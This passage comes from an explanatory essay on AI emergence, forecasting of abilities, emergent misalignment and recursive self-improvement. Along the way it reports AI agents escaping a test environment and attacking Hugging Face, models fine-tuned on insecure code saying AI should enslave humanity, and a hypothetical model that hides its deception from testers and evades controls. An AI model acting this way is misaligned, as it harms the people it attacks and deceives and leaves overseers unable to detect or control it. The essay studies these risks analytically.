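This shows that strict scoring is enough to produce a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' project page. Its claims are narrower than its title. The researchers write that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because Google and DeepMind kept those models private, so they couldn't check the PaLM result on Word in Context that had surprised the experts.

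They were less careful with journalists. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that once researchers change the scoring "the mirage disappears", and all three told Vice in an email that "there's no giant leap of capability".

### Whole answers, surviving jumps and forecasts

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that strict scoring is often the right kind. Someone who types 15 + 23 into ChatGPT wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that neither is useful and that any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior researcher on the Stanford paper, wants to give credit for each correct digit, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024).

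Koyejo and Wei are both right, because Koyejo wants the score to show how a model is improving, while Wei wants it to show whether the model can do the task.

With dangerous abilities, what usually matters is whether a model can complete the whole task. Suppose that breaking into a company's network takes ten steps in a row, and that an agent gets each step right 60% of the time. It will succeed in about 0.6% of its attempts. If the next model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed in about 35%. The company then faces a much greater risk, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

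By the same calculation, a criminal who ran the weaker agent a thousand times would succeed about six times, while a laboratory that tested it a hundred times might well see no successes and report that it was harmless. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that small models can do more than their scores suggest is therefore only partly reassuring.

Wei also argues that some jumps remain under smoother scoring. He and his colleagues had measured loss on six BIG-Bench tests where LaMDA's scores jumped. In all six, loss fell with model size even among the small models that scored at chance, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But on one test, where the model converts phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss also has a large kink at about the size where the score jumps. A strict pass mark can't explain that kink, because loss has no pass mark.

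They also tried methods that give partial credit, on three tests where models write out an answer, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues show that two of the methods, BLEU and ROUGE, still penalize errors heavily. In simulations, the score drops sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. BLEU compares the answer with the correct one partly by matching runs of four words, so under its standard rules a perfect three-word answer gets zero.

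Wei's other examples are harder to explain away. On some tests, the score gets worse through several sizes of model and then rises sharply. In Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, a better chance of getting each token right always means a better chance of getting the whole answer right, so the formula can make a steady improvement look steeper but can't turn it into a decline followed by a jump. Chain-of-thought prompting shows a similar pattern, making small models worse and large ones much better. Wei doubts that a different score would make these curves smooth, but he doesn't test this. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that published work still shows jumps in cases where the model makes a one-step prediction, and in cases where the score is continuous.

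Some critics blame the charts instead. They point out that each step along the horizontal axis multiplies by ten, which squeezes the right-hand side together and makes a gradual rise look sudden. Wei redrew GPT-3's arithmetic scores with evenly spaced steps and found the same spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Critics also say the rise would look gradual if developers trained models of every size in between. Wei concedes that this may be true in theory. Nobody trained a PaLM between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so its score on Word in Context could have risen gradually across that range. But developers don't train every size in between, so customers don't get to use those models.

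The most important reply is about forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues say that an emergent ability, as people describe it, appears sharply and at a point nobody can predict. Their experiments mainly challenge the claim that it appears sharply. They took answers that models had already given, found a score under which the improvement looked smooth, and concluded that it had been predictable. To show that, someone would have to use only small models to predict how well a much larger one will do, before training it and checking the result.

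This is at least imaginable for sums. If three small models get 50%, 60% and 70% of tokens right, one might guess that the next will get 80%, and the formula then gives 11% for ten-token answers. But a forecaster who wants to know whether a model will find a flaw in banking software doesn't know what corresponds to tokens in that task. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, makes this argument in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of her jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as she nears one metre. Anyone who can measure her jump can predict when she will clear it. For many real tasks, especially those that need a chain of reasoning, people may not know what to measure until a model has already succeeded. So a developer may be able to predict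 a large model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, criticised the Stanford paper in Quanta Magazine for not explaining how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when. Wei says he has seen no substantial evidence that smoother scores can predict the strict ones. He says developers could forecast GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but can't forecast some other behaviours even from a model with half the compute.

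Schaeffer came to sound more cautious too. "I think the jury is definitely still out," he said when asked about emergence for Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), a podcast interview. He thought the paper's main lesson was that anyone who wants to predict a model's abilities has to consider how the model improves, how they score it and how much test data they have. That is good advice, and more modest than telling people there is no giant leap. (Forecasting was still a problem that year, when researchers published a paper called *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).)

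### Ng's case that people will see danger coming

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who had dismissed fears of killer AI in 2015, drew a much broader conclusion from the Stanford result. In a 2024 letter in his newsletter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he argues that most abilities develop slowly, in children and in AI. He illustrates this with a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter hid in a closet and got her three-year-old brother to tell Ng that she was in the bathroom. She giggled as she gave the instructions in a loud stage whisper, and her brother overacted badly.

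He explains the mirage with a combination lock that a model can open only by getting ten digits right. If its chance of getting each digit right improves gradually, the lock will seem to open suddenly, but counting the correct digits will show gradual progress. He expects deception and other harmful abilities to grow gradually as well. If AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, he is sure they will see it coming long beforehand and be able to prevent it. He thinks doomsday will remain science fiction as long as developers keep testing and monitoring their systems.

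Schaeffer had drawn a similar conclusion in 2023, when he told Stanford HAI that if AGI emerges "we should be able to see it coming".

Part of this is reasonable. If a model's first attempts at deception are clumsy, developers have a good chance of catching some of them and using them to improve their tests. The Stanford paper also gives reason to think a model is less likely to go from hopeless to expert at something with no sign of progress along the way. People who fear AI only because it might suddenly gain new abilities therefore have less reason to be afraid.

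Some reported jumps came from the scoring, but it doesn't follow, as Ng concludes, that no dangerous ability will appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues tested arithmetic, some BIG-Bench tasks and a few image programs. They didn't test deception, and they explicitly left open whether other abilities might appear suddenly.

Even if every ability grew smoothly with the size of the model, it might still jump from one month to the next, because developers increase size in large steps. The PaLM that beat chance at Word in Context was almost nine times the size of the next smallest version. If a new model gets 90% of digits right where the last one got 60%, Ng's lock goes from opening about once in 165 tries to about once in three, and the public sees no model in between.

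Gradual improvement is also visible only if someone measures partial success. On a combination lock, that means counting the correct digits, but there is no agreed equivalent for deception. Deception can also interfere with its own measurement. Ng knew that his children were trying to fool him because they were bad at it. A model that got better at deceiving people might also get better at hiding this from its testers, who could then catch fewer lies even as it told more.

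Ng's own account of AI history also weakens his argument, because it includes a case where most people did not see gradual progress coming. He says that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised the public even though it came after many years of gradual improvement. Specialists who had followed computer Go were better placed to anticipate it, but a government that relies on such specialists would have to hear from them early enough to act.

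Even if abilities improve gradually, developers can prevent harm only if they check for dangers and have the time and will to act on what they find. Ng's promise depends on that monitoring, but OpenAI noticed the agents that attacked Hugging Face only after they had escaped. That failure isn't evidence about whether hacking ability grows in jumps.

A dangerous ability also doesn't have to be a surprise. The worry about goals that nobody chose, for instance, applies equally if models improve at a steady, predictable rate. A company could chart its agents' growing skill at evading controls, correctly forecast that the next model would be able to get out of its test environment, and train it anyway because a competitor was about to do the same.

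## What later research found about emergence

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by "emergent" abilities. Some mean that scores stay flat as models grow and then rise sharply. Others mean an ability that nobody predicted from earlier models, or a behaviour that nobody trained the model to show. Wei and colleagues' definition requires both a sharp rise and unpredictability. But a sudden change can be predictable, as when water boils, and people can be surprised by a gradual change if they weren't measuring it.

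The argument over scoring methods was mainly about sharp curves. Researchers have since trained their own models to find out what causes those curves, and have tried to forecast abilities before they appear. In separate work, researchers found the best-documented untrained behaviour, which has little to do with a model's size.

### One ability behind many

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Sheng Lu, Iryna Gurevych and colleagues proposed that most emergent abilities are really one ability, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. For example, a model given "sea, mer; dog, chien; bread" may continue with "pain" without being told to translate into French.

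*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments in which Lu's team gave 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon). Without examples in the prompt, the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. One tests knowledge of Hinduism, which takes memory, and the other the grammar of nonsense words. The team concluded that training a model to follow instructions raises its scores without giving it genuine reasoning. If the team is right, many of the 137 abilities on Wei's list are the same ability applied to different tasks.

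The University of Bath's press statement about the study, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), goes much further, describing language models as "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". In it, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the researchers, said that the fear of a model doing something unexpected, innovative and dangerous was "not valid". He also made part of the smokescreen claim, saying that talk of a threat to humanity "diverts attention from the genuine issues". Gurevych was more careful. She said the evidence didn't support the emergence of the complex thinking behind certain threats, but that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

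The experiments did not support the university's headline. A model that needs examples before it can do something harmful is still dangerous if a criminal supplies them. The team also tested existing models, so its results are weak evidence about models that developers might train differently.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, the next month. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, having them write out long attempts at problems with checkable answers and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Berti and colleagues think the results call Lu's findings into question. They point to o1's successor o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of doctorate-level science questions, more than human experts do. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, advised users to leave examples out of their prompts because examples made R1's answers worse.

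Lu's team could reply that reinforcement learning trains reasoning directly, so the new skill is not emergent, and that their account of the older models still holds. That account may well hold, but the reply is not reassuring, because it means a company can add the missing reasoning whenever it works out how to train it. The models also did not stay controllable. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face less than two years after the university called language models safe.

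### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued for comparing models by their pretraining loss, rather than by size or training compute as earlier researchers had done. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had more and better training text than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, outscored it on the MMLU exam despite using less computing power in training.

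Researchers trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily from the beginning. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in both languages, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to climb.

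An ability that appears once a model's loss falls below a threshold can seem to depend on the model's size. With the amount of training text fixed, loss follows the formula L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the loss that would remain however big the model got. Suppose that L∞ is 1.7, N₀ is one billion and α is ½. The loss then reaches 2.2 at four billion parameters, where the square root of N₀/N is 0.5. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.2, one billion parameters are enough to reach the same loss. An ability that seemed to need a large model can therefore appear later in a smaller one.

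Du and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring had produced the threshold. They rescored two of the exams with the Brier score, this time adding up the squared errors for all four options, so a lower score is better. A model that gives each option a 25% chance scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. A model that always gives the first option a 100% chance scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. A model can therefore halve its score by learning to spread its probabilities evenly, without learning any history or law. Du and colleagues saw scores improve in the early stages, but the models were still no better than guessing until the loss reached the threshold. So a smooth curve can be misleading too, because the score can improve when the model's knowledge of the subject has not.

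This is good evidence that some abilities are absent until a certain point in training. But scores rose gradually after that point, so it isn't evidence that models suddenly go from no ability to a high level of skill. The 2.2 threshold is also of little use for models trained on different text, because their losses aren't comparable. Du and colleagues found the threshold by observing models as they crossed it, and they warn that larger models may have no further thresholds.

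Loss doesn't fully explain models' abilities, either. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others in which two models predicted text equally well but had very different abilities. They also describe an experiment by Gu and others, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model started to learn the biographies only when they made up more than a certain proportion of the text. Below that, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The change was also sharp when the researchers measured loss, so strict scoring can't explain it.

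### Luck between training runs

A training run starts from random parameters and presents the text in random order. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell how much of its score is luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 tiny models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the proportion of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

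Suppose one in five training runs succeeds at one model size and three in five succeed at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed, and may report that an ability has emerged. There is also an 8% chance that the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails, which would make the ability seem to disappear with size.

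The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the model's highest loss on any single token. Strict scoring therefore doesn't explain the split. There was also one real jump, at three layers, where successful runs first appeared. But most runs didn't succeed until the models were much larger, so someone who trained only one model of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

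Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, randomised its final layers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs scored close to zero and others 25% or more. A version three times the size, trained on the same mixture, reliably scored around 25% or above.

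The result is less dramatic than it sounds. Random guessing gets 25% on a four-option exam, and the models that scored zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. Much of the apparent ability was learning to answer in that format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers an explanation for the randomness. Its experiments used models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly and unpredictably, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a particular task. But these models, too, are very small by current standards. Companies don't train their largest models dozens of times to see how much the results vary, so nobody outside those companies knows how much chance affects the results.

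Sun and Wang analysed two collections of publicly ranked models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, on a total of twelve tests and found no sharp jumps. Berti and colleagues report that the curves were continuous and sometimes wavy. These results may not contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, because an average over thousands of models from different developers would look smooth even if each model had learned the skill suddenly.

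### What complexity scientists mean by emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the shape of a score curve can't settle whether an ability is emergent. In complexity science, a property is emergent if the parts of a system organise themselves so that people can predict the whole from a simpler description. For example, an engineer can predict how water will flow through a pipe without tracking its molecules. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program may fail every time until a programmer adds the last missing piece, but nobody would call its success emergent.

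They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- an abrupt change of state, like freezing
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task on different tasks

They argue that claims of emergence need stronger evidence for language models than for water, because training adjusts every parameter using an enormous amount of human knowledge. A model that can add may simply have learned addition from its training text. Researchers have to look inside a model to show that something has emerged. In the best-known attempt, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to form an internal picture of the board. But later work suggested that this picture was a large collection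 of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they define as doing more with less. A calculator beats any mathematician at arithmetic, but it can't solve a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. They consider language models capable, but they think emergent intelligence in these models is unproven.

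Krakauer and colleagues' argument counts against the claim on 60 Minutes that models were "teaching themselves skills". It matters less for safety, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same harm whether it used an elegant internal theory or many rules of thumb. They accept that models will probably surpass humans in many capabilities, as calculators already have.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

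Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning of a new ability. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which means they trained them further on a narrow set of examples. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. The researchers used this pattern to estimate how capable a model would need to be to manage the task without fine-tuning.

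Their formula for a model's score is A × max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through a second formula, E = k(log D)^α + C. The researchers fitted both formulas to their results, then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt and used the resulting E as their forecast.

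The researchers fitted the formulas using models with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then used weaker and weaker models to see how far ahead the method could forecast.

| Test | What the model has to do | Compute of the first model with the ability, relative to the models used for the forecast |
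|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions about everyday life | 1.9 times |

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, the method would give only about a year's warning on the first two tests and about six months on the others. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that the method's range is far short of the thousandfold range OpenAI reported for abilities that models had already begun to show.

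Snell and colleagues estimated that Meta's LLaMA 2 would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody could check this forecast at the time because the largest version had only 70 billion. The method requires someone to know which ability to look for and to have examples of it. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

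Task performance was still hard to predict reliably in 2026, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which tries to replace fixed formulas with a more flexible method. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple formula under controlled conditions, but that real models frequently break the pattern. One reason is that training after pretraining can draw out hidden abilities, so two models that used similar amounts of compute may perform very differently. The paper therefore estimates a ceiling, close to the best performance that developers have obtained with a given amount of compute. For safety, a ceiling is more useful than an average, though it still covers only abilities that someone has thought to test.

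### A behaviour nobody trained

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

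Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, which is a trick for getting a model to obey a harmful request. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that an affected model may still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. Other researchers have produced the effect in several companies' models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations about extreme sports.

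Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They found patterns that corresponded to unpleasant characters, and one "toxic persona" pattern had the strongest influence on the misalignment. They also produced the misalignment with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training.

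Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened and weakened such patterns directly. Strengthening a single pattern in a normal model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and they could also bring misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of the patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. So the web text that David Thorstad finds reassuring, because it teaches language models human morality, also teaches them to imitate villains. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code may simply make models more likely to answer as a villain would.

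Emergent misalignment supports the risk researchers' claim that training can produce behaviour nobody chose. It doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal of enslaving anyone. The experimenters had deliberately trained it on bad code, and it misbehaved only in words, on a minority of the questions. Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. But a developer has to notice the problem before repairing it, and a test of the model's coding would not reveal what it says about humanity.

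The behaviour may also become easier to predict. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varies a lot from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Which claims survive

Abilities don't generally appear at a fixed model size, because the amount of training text and chance also affect when a model acquires them. Some of the published jumps came from the scoring method, but not all of them did. Even under continuous scoring, some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model reaches a certain loss, and individual training runs can succeed or fail outright.

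The claim about unforeseen abilities has held up better. Researchers can predict a model's loss well and can often extrapolate a trend that has already started, but they get little warning of an ability that no current model has. This is partly because today's methods are limited, and better ones could give more warning. For now, a company is telling the truth when it tells legislators that its next model may be able to do things its engineers didn't predict.

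Untrained behaviour has the most direct experimental support, since several teams have deliberately produced emergent misalignment and found some of its causes. A badly chosen set of training examples can produce it without a bigger model. But none of these experiments showed a model suddenly gaining an ability that could threaten humanity, so anyone who cites "emergence" as proof of that danger is overstating the research.

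## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Evan Hubinger rates the risk from present models as low, so his fear of extinction depends on recursive self-improvement. People already use AI to help build new AI systems. The dispute is over whether that help compounds, with each generation of AI making the next one arrive sooner.

### Good's argument, and the step it skips

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, made the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

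AI self-improvement can involve a whole laboratory as well as a single program rewriting its own code, which is what people often picture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement in which AI agents, people, automatic tests and computing equipment each do part of the work.

Good skipped a step, however. Progress runs away only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and it slows down if improvements get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, accepts that the central question is whether each improvement does speed up the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he calls this "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or roughly how much intelligence a machine gains from the intelligence it puts into improving itself.

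Suppose researchers could measure AI's ability with a single number, and its first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. The total time never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 40 months, no matter how many doublings there are. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the second takes 14.4 months and progress keeps slowing.

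| Doublings | Ability compared with the start | Months, if each takes 0.7 times as long | Months, if each takes 12 | Months, if each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 times | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| 5 | 32 times | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 39 | 120 | 312 |
| 20 | about a million times | just under 40 | 240 | 2,240 |

If AI ability keeps doubling every 12 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in ten years. That growth is exponential, but it needn't be an explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which also grows exponentially but doesn't suddenly make anyone rich.

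The accelerating pattern can't last until month 40, because the eighteenth doubling would have to take less than a day, while training a large model takes weeks or months. But even if the pattern breaks after five doublings, ability will have grown 32-fold in under three years, instead of the five years it would have taken at the steady pace.

### What can slow the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns Good's argument into a testable condition. It starts with algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Doubling efficiency from 1 to 2 units adds one unit, but doubling it again to 4 adds two. The second doubling therefore takes less time than the first only if the pace of discovery has more than doubled.

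Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even without extra staff or computers, is a + b × c > 1. A 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the pace of discovery by a% and raises AI's ability by b%. A 1% rise in AI's ability speeds up discovery by c%. If the sum is below 1, progress gradually slows to a stop.

For example, suppose that a is 0.2, b is 2 and c is 0.3. The sum is 0.8, so progress slows. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 0.5, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates. (The 0.7 column in the table corresponds to a sum of about 1.5, and the 1.2 column to about 0.74.)

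In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* alone is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can still speed up if enough people join in, because they can work in parallel and share what they learn. This makes it hard to tell how much of AI's recent progress is due to AI. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, and the world's supply of AI chips has been more than tripling. Progress might be faster simply because companies are spending more on staff and chips.

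Computing power could also slow the loop. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models. Even an AI system that quickly thought of many improvements would have to wait for computers to test them. Data is another possible limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can produce endless practice problems in mathematics and programming and keep those with answers that check out. Where nobody can easily check an answer, developers may need more data from people and the real world.

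The work that people still do can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for programming and two for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if the programming took no time at all, the other two weeks would limit the gain to fivefold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

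### What the companies have measured

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

Those tools are long out of date. In February 2026, METR reported from a follow-up study that programmers from the first trial now finished about 18% sooner with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. METR suspected the true gain was bigger because many programmers refused to do certain tasks without AI, which kept those tasks out of the comparison. In a METR survey published that May, technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, but these were again their own estimates.

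Anthropic reports much larger effects. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

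Favaro and Clark also report a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Anthropic's model Mythos Preview as without any AI. They think the true figure was somewhat lower, and cite METR's finding that programmers overestimate such gains.

Anthropic has a test that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make that code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could make it 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how slow the original code was, but the models and the researcher all started from the same code, so the comparison is fair.

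The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Claude is getting better at suggesting what to do when a researcher has made a poor choice, but it seldom improves on a good one. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the human did. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

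In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, on this scale, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous on any of it.

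Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A model that wrongly reports a task as finished may make the same mistake when it rates the task, so the 26% needs an outside check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic has said it will let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'.

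Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it measures a share of the work, not how fast the work goes. If it refers to 26% of everyone's working time, and that work took no time while everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger, since Claude also speeds up some of the work it doesn't lead.

OpenAI's figures show a steep rise in its researchers' use of coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of computing for the median researcher's coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power going to such agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company presumably thinks the agents are worth paying for, but its spending doesn't show how much they speed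 up its research.

### Easy improvements and hard ones

AI agents may be making the easiest improvements to AI. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot saves a lot of work at first, then runs out of apples it can reach. A better robot could reach a bit higher.

Anthropic's 52-fold speedup came from code with plenty of room for improvement. METR tried something harder, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which enthusiasts compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. When it gave six AI models the already optimised code and up to $10,000 each, they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports.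 (The company Prime Intellect has reported that agents beat the human baseline on the speedrun, so this result may not last.)

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a task with no score to improve. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so that the answers couldn't be looked up, and gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, computers for experiments and web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

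The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had suggested approaches much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times without getting an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

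When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and companies have released stronger models since. The team also included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who already expected AI's effects to arrive slowly, though the team published the reviews so that others could check them.

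Anthropic anticipated the objection that AI lacks judgement about what to research. Favaro and Clark reply that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, a company could do research much faster with people choosing the direction and AI doing everything else. But its people would still limit the pace, as they do in the ten-week project.

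Judgement might also improve suddenly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is a lot like mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, he writes, and now one has solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. The comparison leaves out that software can check a proof, whereas testing a new training method at full scale can take months and a great deal of money.

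### Is the loop strong enough yet?

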